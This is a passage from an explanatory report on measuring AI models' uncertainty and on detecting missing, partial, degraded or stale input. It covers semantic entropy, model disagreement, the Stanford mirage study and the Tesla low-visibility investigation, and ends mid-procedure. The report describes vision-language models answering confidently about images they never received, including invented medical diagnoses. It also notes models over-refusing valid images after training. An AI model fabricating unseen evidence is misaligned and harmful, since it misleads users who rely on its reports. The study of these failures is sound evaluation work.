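Answer frequency ignores how the remaining answers are spread. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed at Oxford, takes account of every group.

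1. They draw ten answers from the model. They also draw one at a low temperature, which favours the most likely tokens, and grade that one for correctness.
2. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Wednesday" and "It shuts early on Wednesdays" belong together. A second language model judges each implication.
3. They calculate the entropy of the groups:

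SE = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of probability in group i, and ln is the natural logarithm. The full version computes pᵢ by adding the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescaling the totals to sum to 1. If the tester can't see token probabilities, a simpler version sets pᵢ to the group's share of the sampled answers. The two versions performed about equally well.

For the library's chatbot, the groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

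SE = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. If the chatbot had instead named Wednesday six times and four other days once each, the largest share would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise to 1.23 nats.

Grouping by meaning matters because different wordings can express the same answer. If all ten answers named the same day in different words, entropy calculated from exact wording would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, while semantic entropy would be 0.

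Semantic entropy requires generating ten answers and comparing them. Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with one member of each existing group, in both directions. Ten answers that all differ in meaning would take 45 comparisons, or up to 90 judgements. Semantic entropy is not a probability, so a tester must convert it into one before calculating an ECE, but can calculate its AUROC directly.

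Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight models on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and maths. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording.

They also adapted the method to paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who were notable enough for a Wikipedia page but had little else written about them online. The researchers split the text into 150 factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy across each claim's questions. This average predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was true.

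Grouping answers badly can cause false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put these answers in different groups and reported uncertainty. The year was right every time, and the exact day probably didn't matter.

### Ten identical wrong answers

Now suppose the chatbot learned only last year's timetable and answers "Wednesday" ten times. There is one group with a share of 1:

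SE = −1 × ln 1 = 0

The answer frequency is also 1, its best possible value, so both methods give maximum confidence to a wrong answer. Repeated sampling can detect answers that vary, but it misses an error the model makes every time. Drawing a hundred samples would not help, because they would all come from the same weights.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to find what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They explicitly exclude errors that a model learned from wrong training data and systematic failures of reasoning.

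A model can give the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question, even when it has seen that question in training. Common misconceptions appear often in training text, so a model may repeat them very consistently. A tester who discards every answer that changes between runs will raise accuracy among the rest, but repeating the question can't detect the errors that remain.

### Ensembles of networks

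Engineers can look for stable errors with a deep ensemble, which is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. They compare the networks' predictions on each input.

Suppose a car's rear-camera system uses two networks to decide whether the path is clear. If both give "clear" a probability of 0.5, their predictions agree and indicate that the frame is ambiguous. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but each prediction is fairly confident. The averaged prediction has 1 bit of uncertainty, while each network's prediction has 0.47 bits. The 0.53-bit difference measures the networks' disagreement, which engineers treat as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

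An ensemble of five networks takes about five times the computation of one network to train and run. Abbasli and colleagues describe Monte Carlo dropout as a simpler approximation that takes less computation. The program passes the input through one network several times, switching off a different random selection of its units each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. This still requires several passes and open-box access. Abbasli and colleagues add that such methods can give overconfident estimates if the underlying predictions are badly calibrated.

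The networks in an ensemble usually learn from the same data, so they can have the same gaps. If no training frame showed a muddy lens, each network must extrapolate when the lens is muddy. Their different starting weights may lead them to different predictions, but they could also all give "clear" a probability of 0.9, and the disagreement would then be zero.

### Disagreement between different language models

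Training several large language models just to compare them would cost most organisations too much, so Hamidieh and colleagues, a team led from MIT, use models that different developers have already trained. They measure how similar two answers are in meaning using embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes from each text.

1. They sample answers from the model under test and from other models of similar size.
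2. They calculate self-disagreement, which is 1 minus the average similarity among the tested model's own answers.
3. They calculate total uncertainty, which is 1 minus the average similarity between the tested model's answers and the other models' answers.
4. They subtract self-disagreement from total uncertainty to get the disagreement between models.

Suppose similarity is 1 for the same day and 0 for different days. The tested chatbot answers "Wednesday" twice, so its self-disagreement is 0. Four other models answer twice each, and two of their eight answers are "Wednesday". The average similarity between the chatbot's answers and theirs is 0.25, so total uncertainty is 0.75. All of it comes from disagreement between the models, so sampling only the chatbot repeatedly would not have revealed it.

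Hamidieh and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, on ten tasks. They compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from a single model, so both methods used ten answers. Across all models and tasks, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.707 for self-disagreement. The gain was larger for GPT-4o on a set of short factual questions, from 0.59 to 0.70. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same questions, the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58, still not much better than guessing.

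Comparing models seems most useful where asking one model repeatedly works least well. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, disagreement between models was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This is evidence against other researchers' proposal to save computation by consulting a second model only when the first gives inconsistent answers, since a chatbot that answers "Wednesday" ten times would never trigger the second opinion.

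Some of the gains were measured on few wrong answers. The three largest average improvements were 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, 0.14 on conversational questions and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. Each task had only 100 prompts, and the models were right on more than 90% of the conversational and translation prompts. For Mistral 7B on the conversational questions, the AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.82, but the model was 95% accurate, so there were only about five wrong answers to detect. The HotpotQA result is more convincing because the models got between 29% and 42% of those questions wrong.

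Consulting other models sometimes made the estimate worse. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.63 on maths word problems and from 0.81 to 0.71 on questions from Google searches. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that the estimate for a strong model can get worse when less reliable models disagree with its correct answers. That could explain the maths result, since Llama was the most accurate of the five models, but not the result on Google searches, where two of the others were more accurate.

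Disagreement between models works best as a sign of error on questions with one correct answer, because models tend to agree when they are right and give different answers when they are wrong. The AUROC of this measure was higher on tasks where the models succeeded on the same questions (a correlation of 0.72). The measure worked poorly on news summaries, because two good summaries can differ a great deal.

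### When models share an error

Agreement among five models would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. If each model were wrong on 20% of questions, all five would then be wrong together on only 0.03%. But if all five had learned the same wrong answers to 5% of the questions from the same outdated web pages, they would be wrong together at least 5% of the time, which is more than 150 times as often. Their answers to those questions would also match, so total uncertainty on them would be 0.

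Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that models with similar training data or designs can share errors, and that disagreement between them then underestimates the uncertainty. They chose models from different developers partly for this reason. Slightly altered copies of one model would tend to repeat the original's mistakes. However, different developers also train on much of the same public text, so their models may still draw facts from the same sources.

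The problem is worse when the error is in the context. For example, every model that receives the outdated note about the dentist's appointment will probably answer "Tuesday". Adding more models cannot reveal the mistake, because none of them has the new date. A second opinion helps here only if it draws on another record, such as the dentist's calendar.

### Classifiers trained on graded answers

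A tester who has many graded answers can train a classifier to predict when the model will be wrong. The classifier can use the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer. These can hold information that doesn't appear in the output, such as whether a name is familiar.

1. The tester gives the model questions with known answers and records whether it gets each one right.
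2. For each question, the program saves the activations from the model's last layer.
3. The tester trains a small classifier to predict "right" or "wrong" from these numbers.
4. For a new question, the classifier turns the activations into a probability that the answer is right.

Grading answers takes most of the effort. About a thousand graded answers can be enough, particularly if the training also adjusts the language model's weights. After training, each estimate takes very little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway. Testers without access to the language model's internals can train a separate model on the text of the questions and graded answers.

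Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate the probability that they would answer a question correctly, called P(IK), short for "I know". The estimate doesn't require a proposed answer, so a model can make it before writing anything. A model trained on trivia could partly distinguish which maths, story and programming questions it would get right, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant source or a useful hint, although the training had used questions alone.

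Such a classifier may be learning which questions are hard for any model, rather than what the particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability but different training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so P(IK) seems to depend at least partly on what the particular model knows.

A classifier trained on a model's activations is less reliable on questions unlike those in its training set. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the last layer's activations, and its average AUROC was 0.687, below the 0.790 of semantic entropy. It did worse still when they tested it on a different set of questions from the one used in training. A classifier trained on enquiries about opening hours could therefore fail on enquiries about copyright.

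A classifier also learns the errors in its answer key. If the grader marks "Wednesday" correct because the key contains last year's timetable, the classifier will learn to give that answer a high probability. Unlike the sampling methods, a classifier can learn to flag an error the model makes consistently, if the graded set includes similar errors marked wrong.

### How the methods compare

The results depend heavily on the models, questions and implementation, as these average AUROCs show.

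| Method | Farquhar and colleagues, six models on five tasks | Hamidieh and colleagues, Mistral 7B on eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | 0.584 |
| P(True) | 0.698 | 0.486 |
| Entropy of exact wordings | 0.691 | not tested |
| Classifier on activations | 0.687 | not tested |
| Probability of the whole answer | not tested | 0.572 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | not tested | 0.615 |
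| Similarity among repeated answers | not tested | 0.617 |
| Total uncertainty across models | not tested | 0.718 |

Semantic entropy clearly beats P(True) in both studies, but its AUROC differs by 0.2 between them, so a published AUROC may not hold for another system. Most of these results also come from small open-weight models, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are no longer current. The ranking of methods is a reasonable guide to what to try first, but a test on the system's own questions should decide which to keep.

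### Training with random noise

All these methods estimate the confidence of an already trained model. A team at KAIST, a South Korean university, tried to reduce overconfidence before ordinary training begins. Their paper, "Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration", appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 9 April 2026, according to KAIST's announcement, *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"* (2026).

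Engineers normally start training from random weights. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, an earlier preprint, found that such a network can already be very confident. Its random weights happen to favour some labels over others, although it has not learned anything. They correct this with a short warm-up:

1. They generate images of pure random noise and give each one a random label.
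2. They train the network on these images, drawing new noise and new labels at every step.
3. They then train it on real photographs in the usual way.

Nothing in the noise predicts the label, so the network does best by giving every label the same probability. With ten labels, its confidence falls to about 0.1, which matches the accuracy of random guessing.

Cheon and Paik tested the warm-up on small image classifiers with two to six layers, trained on 500 to 32,000 photographs. It reduced ECE in every condition, and most for deeper networks with little training data. The warmed-up networks were also better calibrated than ordinary ones at the same accuracy, so higher accuracy does not fully explain the benefit. When tested on images from a different collection, the warmed-up networks had lower confidence and were better at separating these images from the familiar kind.

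KAIST expects the method to apply to nearly all deep learning models and links initial overconfidence to hallucination, but the preprint's experiments do not support such broad claims. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they used simple tasks and small networks, and they did not test language models. There is also reason to doubt that the warm-up would fix overconfidence in chatbots, because many base language models are already well calibrated on short answers and much of the damage to calibration appears during post-training, long after the warm-up would have ended.

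### Access, cost and blind spots

| Method | Access | Cost | Characteristic blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost nothing beyond the answer | Wrong answers that post-training has made very probable |
| Stated confidence | Text | One short extra reply | Errors hidden by a habit of writing high numbers |
| P(True) | Probability of one token | One extra call, or more with sampled answers | Errors that the model accepts again when it checks |
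| Answer frequency | Text | About ten answers and a way to group them | The same wrong answer every time |
| Semantic entropy | Text, with token probabilities optional | About ten answers and up to 90 judgements of meaning | The same wrong meaning every time |
| Ensemble of networks | Control of training, or the weights for dropout | Several trained networks, or several passes through one | Gaps in the training data that the networks share |
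| Disagreement between language models | Text from several models | About ten answers in total and a similarity measure | Errors that the models share, including errors in a shared context |
| Classifier on activations | Activations and graded answers | Grading and training, then very little per answer | New kinds of question, and errors in the answer key |
| Random-noise warm-up | Control of training from the start | A short extra stage of training | Errors learned later from real data |

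## Checking whether the input is present and complete

The methods in the previous section estimate confidence from whatever input reaches the model. If a photograph fails to upload and the model describes it anyway, ten repeated answers may all agree even though the model never received the picture. Testers therefore need a separate way to check the input.

### Absent, partial, degraded and stale input

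An input is absent when nothing arrives, as when an upload fails. It is partial when only some of it arrives, as when a contract is missing its seventh page. A degraded input holds less information than it should, like a frame from a camera with mud on the lens. A stale input was once accurate but no longer is. For example, a car's frozen rear camera may keep sending the last clear frame while a child walks behind the car.

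Stale input is especially hard to recognise from its content, because a frozen camera frame looks just like a live one. Only the time of capture would reveal the fault. Later sections cover lost conversation history and intact inputs of an unfamiliar kind.

### "Nothing detected" and "nothing could be detected"

A rear-camera system may report "clear" because the camera has a good view of an empty path or because it has no view at all.

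Suppose there is an obstacle behind the car on 1% of trips, and a working sensor detects 99% of obstacles and never gives a false alarm. In 10,000 trips, the sensor detects 99 of the 100 obstacles and reports "clear" on the other 9,901 trips, one of which has an obstacle. The risk after a "clear" reading is 1 in 9,901, or about 0.01%.

If mud covers the lens and the system still reports "clear" whenever it finds nothing, it will report "clear" on all 10,000 trips, including the 100 with an obstacle. The reading carries no information, so the risk of an obstacle is still 1%, about a hundred times what the system reports.

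If mud covers the lens on one trip in a hundred, then over 10,000 trips the sensor misses about one obstacle in the 9,900 trips when it works and one in the 100 trips when it is blocked. Blockages affect only 1% of trips but account for half of the missed obstacles, doubling the overall risk after a "clear" reading to 0.02%. The system needs a third output, such as "unable to check", and a reliable way of deciding when to give it.

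### Why the reason for a gap matters

Engineers often fill gaps in data with a typical value, such as the average. Whether this does much harm depends on why the data are missing, and statisticians distinguish three cases:

- Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with any of the values.
- Data are missing at random, a confusing name, if the chance of a gap depends only on values that someone recorded.
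- Data are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after allowing for everything on record.

For example, a river gauge might be set up to record the water level each day for 100 days. The level is 1 metre on 90 ordinary days and 4 metres on 10 flood days, so the true average is 1.3 metres. If a loose battery makes the gauge miss ten days at random, it will typically miss nine ordinary days and one flood day, and the remaining days will still average 1.3 metres. If the gauge instead fails more often in cold weather, and a thermometer recorded the temperature, an engineer may be able to estimate the missing levels from the cold days when the gauge worked.

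But suppose the floods knock out the gauge on eight of the ten flood days. The remaining 92 readings average 1.07 metres. Filling the gaps with that average makes those eight days look ordinary, and the completed table doesn't show which values were measured.

A safer practice is to keep a separate column that marks each missing value. In this example, the marks would be a better flood warning than the readings. A model could learn this pattern from past data, but the pattern would stop holding as soon as someone installed a sturdier gauge. Finding out why a value is missing takes outside evidence, such as a second gauge downstream, because a flat battery and a flood leave the same blank.

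### Mirage answers

Vision-language models answer questions about images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026), a Stanford study, tested what models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do when the image is left out.

The Phantom-0 test has 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays and brain scans to birds, circuits and licence plates. Each question, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", refers to an image, but the model receives only the text, with no notice that the image is missing. GPT-5 judges whether each response mentions the missing image or expresses any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that do neither. The measure is slightly loose, because a general answer that described no image would also count as a mirage if it expressed no doubt.

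The leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all gave mirage answers more than 60% of the time on average. The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342", and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues then added an instruction like those testers commonly use to keep models to the evidence. It included the sentence "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most models now gave mirage answers 90% to 100% of the time. The models noticed missing images more often in ordinary chat interfaces than in developers' programming interfaces, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed that advantage.

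The invented medical images tended to show disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing image, 200 times each. It diagnosed diseases more often than it reported normal findings or refused to answer, and its frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. These prompts also falsely stated that one image was attached, so the results show what happens when software miscounts the files. They may overstate the problem in other cases.

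OpenAI reportedly ran a similar test, in which its o3 model answered 86.7% of questions after the testers had deleted the images. This figure is not directly comparable with the Stanford ones because the tests used different models, questions and scoring criteria. A question that demands a short answer leaves less room to mention a missing image, and answering a question is not the same as expressing no uncertainty. One added instruction pushed most of the Stanford models above 90%, so two tests could easily differ by 20 or 30 points even if the models were the same.

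### Good scores without images

A mirage answer can be correct, which makes it harder to catch. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six well-known tests of image and video understanding, with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests at the upper end.

Guessing accounts for part of the score without images, so images contribute more than a quarter of what the models can do. On MMMU-Pro, a general test, GPT-5.1 answered 76% of the questions correctly with images and 48% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. But Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having four options, so random guessing would get 25%. Measured from that baseline, GPT-5.1 kept 23 of 51 points, or 45%, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

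The researchers also trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion weights, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA dataset, without any of the images. On held-out questions from the same dataset, still without images, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. The model had learned patterns in how the questions were written, and the radiologists had no such training. The result is therefore evidence that the test is flawed, and we can conclude little from it about who reads X-rays better.

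Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking it to guess lowered its accuracy on all three tests the researchers tried. They suggest that the model answers in a different, more cautious way when it is told to guess, but they did not examine its internal workings. A tester who wants to know what happens after a failed upload should therefore not mention the failure in the prompt.

Asadi and colleagues propose fixing the tests by removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three tests. On one of them, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing on five-option questions. The procedure probably selects questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, so the new score may understate how well the model uses images. Asadi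 and colleagues advise using such scores only to compare the models included in the procedure.

### Why models describe images they never received

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. If the question alone usually predicts the correct answer, a model loses little in training by ignoring the image. They prove that the average loss is

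L(ignores image) − L(uses image) = I(A; V | Q)

L is the average training penalty of the best possible model of each type. I(A; V | Q) is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose that 90% of the answers to one type of question are "yes" and the image always determines the answer. The image then adds only 0.47 bits per answer, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. The training penalty therefore pushes the model less strongly to learn to use the image.

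Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing or wrong image, so the model is never trained to respond correctly to one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model behaves as if it had filled in the most likely image for the question. This is the same mistake as filling a gap in the river data with an average, except that the typical image in a medical collection shows an abnormality, because people mostly save and discuss scans that show something interesting. That would explain why the invented images tend to show disease.

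In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that mirage answers may have two causes. Sometimes a model answers from the wording alone, and sometimes it forms an internal representation of an image that does not exist. They trained small classifiers on the activations of two open-weight models to separate mirage-like answers from others. A simple classifier that saw one answer at a time was right 57% to 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers that compared two matched answers were right 71% to 97% of the time, but a system in use has no matched answer for comparison.

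### Missing parts, missing views and omitted text

Partial input is harder to notice than absent input because most of the expected content is there. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 118 photographs, each edited to remove one expected part of an object, such as an aeroplane's engines. The models were asked whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. They correctly reported the part at least 93% of the time on the original photographs, but correctly answered "not visible" between 44.1% and 75.4% of the time on the edited ones.

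Some models' errors were more serious than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, but chose "hard to see" for 39.8% of the edited photographs and "clearly visible" for only 16.1%. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored slightly higher, but chose "clearly visible" for 51.7%. Longer reasoning did not help GPT-5.2. One model cropped a photograph to inspect an aeroplane's missing tail surface, then concluded that the crop had cut the part off.

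Guo and colleagues also gave the models a simulated object-detector result in which the part was not found. Most models still noticed fewer than 75% of the removals. The researchers regard this as stubbornness, but distrusting a detector can be reasonable if it often misses parts that are present. They tested a real detector, YOLOE, which at its default setting found the part in only 8% of the original photographs and falsely detected it in 2.6% of the edited ones. If half the photographs are edited, a "not detected" result from YOLOE lowers the chance that the part is present only from 50% to 49%.

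A model can contain information that something is missing but make little use of it when answering. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) tested an older model, LLaVA-1.5, with yes-or-no questions about photographs. The model answered 95% of the questions correctly when the thing asked about was in the photograph and 48% when it was not. Yet some units inside the network responded differently to words for absent things. Switching these units off lowered the 48% to 41.5%, and doubling their activity raised it to 50.5%, so they had only a small effect on the answers.

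Whether a model reports that an image is missing can depend on the task. *OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,300 questions about pairs of photographs of the same scene, then repeated them to four models without the photographs. Three of the four never refused. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, refused all 300 questions about whether the two views were consistent and 293 of 300 about which objects were closer together, but only 21 of 700 that asked it to count objects. The counting prompt required a single number, which may have discouraged refusals, although the other prompts also required a fixed format.

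Without the photographs, Gemma's refusals reduced its accuracy on the consistency questions to 0%. LLaVA-OneVision-2 answered "yes" every time and scored 50%, as it did with the photographs. Someone comparing only the accuracies without photographs would prefer LLaVA-OneVision-2, even though it never indicated that the photographs were missing.

Text can have gaps too. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests models on omitted text, has the subtitle "Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing". A missing paragraph leaves no tokens behind, so a model has to infer the gap from the surrounding text. A jump from clause 6 to clause 8 in a contract is a clue, but if the clauses aren't numbered, the contract may read perfectly well with one missing. If the full document is available, comparing the two versions with ordinary software is far more reliable than asking a language model whether the text seems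 complete.

### Asking the model whether it has enough

A simple check would be to ask the model whether its input is sufficient. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested this with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model was given either a film's poster or a plot summary. It had to name the film's genres, state whether the input was enough, and predict what its answer would be with both. The researchers then supplied the missing half and compared the new answer with the prediction.

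The models greatly underestimated how much the missing half of the input would change their answers. They predicted that a median of 9.6% of film answers would change, but the median was 70.1%. With a looser comparison of the genre lists, the figure was still 62.9%. In a driving task, the models received three of a car's six camera views. They predicted that the missing views would change 1.8% of the answers, but 28.7% changed. The driving task had only 55 questions, and a changed answer is not always a better one.

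When a model reported that its input was insufficient, restoring the missing half usually changed the answer. For films, it did so 77.6% of the time, but flags placed at random would have been right about 70% of the time because so many answers changed overall. The models flagged only 13.9% of the film answers that changed, compared with 58.6% in the driving task. All of these figures are medians across models and conditions.

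The original prompt told models that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing half would add nothing. Removing this sentence raised the predicted changes for films from 10.3% to 32.0% in two models, but this was still well below the actual changes in most cases. A model's statement that it has enough information is therefore weak evidence that it does.

### Training and detection remedies

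Ahmed and colleagues tried to reduce mirage answers by training models on situations that ordinary training leaves out. They paired each question with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. The model had to answer when given the correct image and decline when given any of the others. In an earlier stage, they trained the connection between vision and language to match questions with their images.

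The method was applied to ten models, some of them several times with different random seeds. The share of mirage answers on invalid images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, and black images no longer produced any mirage answers. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right kind, such as one patient's X-ray in place of another's. Generic refusal training did not have the same effect.

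The trained models also refused some valid images, with rates ranging from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of one model. Even 3.5% is a lot if failures are rare. If one upload in 1,000 fails, a model with that refusal rate would turn away about 35 people with valid images for each missing image it caught. Counting the attached files would catch the missing image without turning those people away.

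Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, leave the vision-language model unchanged and put a separate detector in front of it. The detector, TC-LIA, uses a network that represents images and text in the same form. It measures how closely small patches of the image match the question at each layer, on the assumption that the match strengthens in later layers if the image is relevant. They tested it with equal numbers of correct images, wrong images of the same kind, unrelated images and black images.

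The reported mirage rate understates how often invalid inputs get through, because it is calculated as a share of all inputs, including valid ones. Since 75% of the inputs were invalid, a system that answered everything would score 75%. The 14 unprotected models scored 57.3% to 75.0%, which means they answered 76% to 100% of invalid inputs. TC-LIA scored 7.5%, which means it let through 10% of them. It correctly classified 83.5% of all inputs as related, unrelated or blank. A fuller version, which also used the model's own assessment of the image, let through 8% to 10% of invalid inputs and was 84.5% to 88.4% accurate. Its checks added about 6.5% to the time each answer took, but it works on a single image and would examine only the first frame of a video.

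### Reduced visibility in Tesla's driving system

A driver-assistance system has to recognise poor input while the car is moving. Tesla's Full Self-Driving detects the road ahead using only cameras, and a separate function called degradation detection is supposed to warn the driver when visibility is poor. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October 2024 after a Tesla with Full Self-Driving engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

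By March 2026, NHTSA had raised the investigation to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a recall, according to Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026). The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Conditions in the crashes included sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In each crash, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

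This resembles the blocked-lens example, except that the data are missing not at random. Glare and fog can hide a vehicle from the driver as well as the camera, so the system may lose information just when the driver most needs a warning.

Tesla updated the warning function after the fatal crash, but Jalopnik reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. In July 2026 the case was still an engineering analysis, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report. NHTSA had sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. The requests cover an internal document about radar, which Tesla began removing from its cars in 2021, and a 2024 change that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. The investigation could still end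 without a recall.

Fog, dust and glare affect radar much less than they affect a camera, so if radar detects a vehicle where the camera shows an empty road, there is reason to warn the driver. A second camera behind the same dirty windscreen would provide a much weaker check, because the dirt could block both views.

### An input-removal test

A tester can find out how a particular system handles bad input by damaging good input on purpose. For a chatbot that assesses photographs of rashes, the test could run as follows:

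1. Collect at least 100 real cases with known answers. Run each one twice without changes, to see how much the answers and confidences vary by themselves.
2. Remove the photograph and leave everything else as it was. Use the finished product where possible, since a chat interface may behave differently from the model behind it.
3. Replace the photograph with a black image, so that a file is present but empty.
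4. Swap in another patient's rash with a different diagnosis, then an unrelated picture, such as a bus.
5. Degrade the original in steps by blurring, darkening or cropping it. For a video system, also repeat an old frame.
6. Record the answer, its confidence and any warning each time. Then restore the original photograph and check that the usual answer returns.

The same steps work for other inputs. For a document, the tester can remove it, supply blank pages, swap in another customer's document or delete a few paragraphs. If a system has several inputs, the tester should change one at a time and then try combinations of inputs that are likely to fail together.

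| Change | Desired result | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The system reports that the photograph is missing | A description or diagnosis at the usual confidence |
| Blank | The system reports that the image is empty | The same |
| Swap for another rash | The diagnosis changes to match the new photograph | The old diagnosis remains |
| Swap for a bus | The system points out the mismatch | Any diagnosis |
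| Degrade | Confidence falls as accuracy falls | Accuracy falls but confidence does not |
| Repeat an old frame | The system reports that the frame is out of date | The system treats it as current |

Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time with photographs, with an average confidence of 0.82, and 55% of the time without them, with an average confidence of 0.80. Its confidence is about right with photographs but 25 percentage points too high without them. An ordinary calibration test would miss this because nearly all its cases would include photographs.

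The system may have used the photograph even if its answer doesn't change, because a detailed description from the patient may be enough for the right diagnosis. The swaps help if the text doesn't give the answer away. A changed answer is weak evidence that the system used the photograph if its answers already varied when nothing changed. Even if the chatbot reports all 100 missing photographs, its true failure rate could be about 3%, since a system with that rate would pass such a test about 5% of the time.

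### Checks outside the model

Ordinary software can do many of these checks before the model receives anything. It can count the attached files, confirm that each one opens, compare the number of pages with the number expected, and reject an image whose pixels are all the same colour. It can also compare a frame's timestamp with the current time. These checks take little computation and don't depend on what the model learned in training.

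The checks should run just before the input goes to the model. If software counts the attachments when the user selects them and the upload then fails, it may send the model a message saying that one image is attached. That message made mirage answers more common in the Stanford study. When the count is zero, the software should hold the question back and prompt the user to upload the photograph again. Sending the question with a warning is less safe because the model may answer anyway.

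| Fault | Check outside the model | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Absent input | Count the files that reach the model | A file that opens but is blank |
| Partial input | Compare pages, length or number of views with a record of what was sent | Parts that were never in the record |
| Degraded input | Measure brightness and sharpness, or compare with another type of sensor | A small smear over the one area that matters |
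| Stale input | Compare the time of capture with the clock | An old file with a new date |

Software outside the model can't easily tell whether an intact photograph is relevant to the question. A model may recognise that the photograph shows a bus, or that it shows a right arm when the patient mentions a left one. So it is worth having the model check relevance once software has confirmed that the input is present, although the results for wrong images of the right kind suggest that it will miss some mismatches. The model can also compare its answers with and without the image for another clue, though this requires a second answer. Identical answers are ambiguous, because the image may confirm what the text already suggested.

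Both kinds of check can pass an input that is missing something nobody thought to send. For example, a patient may upload a sharp, recent photograph of a harmless mole but not mention a more worrying one on their back.

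## Telling missing knowledge from knowledge the model cannot recall

Many questions come without a photograph or document, so the model has to answer from its weights. Suppose someone asks a chatbot where the rock band Oasis played their first gig, and it names the wrong club. The fact may be missing from its weights, perhaps because the training text hardly mentioned it. Or the fact may be stored there, but the model fails to produce it in response to this question. Encoding means having a fact stored in the weights, and recall means being able to produce it when asked.

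A wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacks a fact or can't recall it, but the remedies differ. More training text or a larger model may supply a missing fact. If the model has encoded the fact but can't recall it, a different question or more computation may be enough.

### How WikiProfile separates encoding from recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia. It needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the procedure would run as follows:

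1. The model receives the article's text up to the point just before the club's name and continues it. In a second version, the text ends with a direct question about the club instead. These are the encoding tasks.
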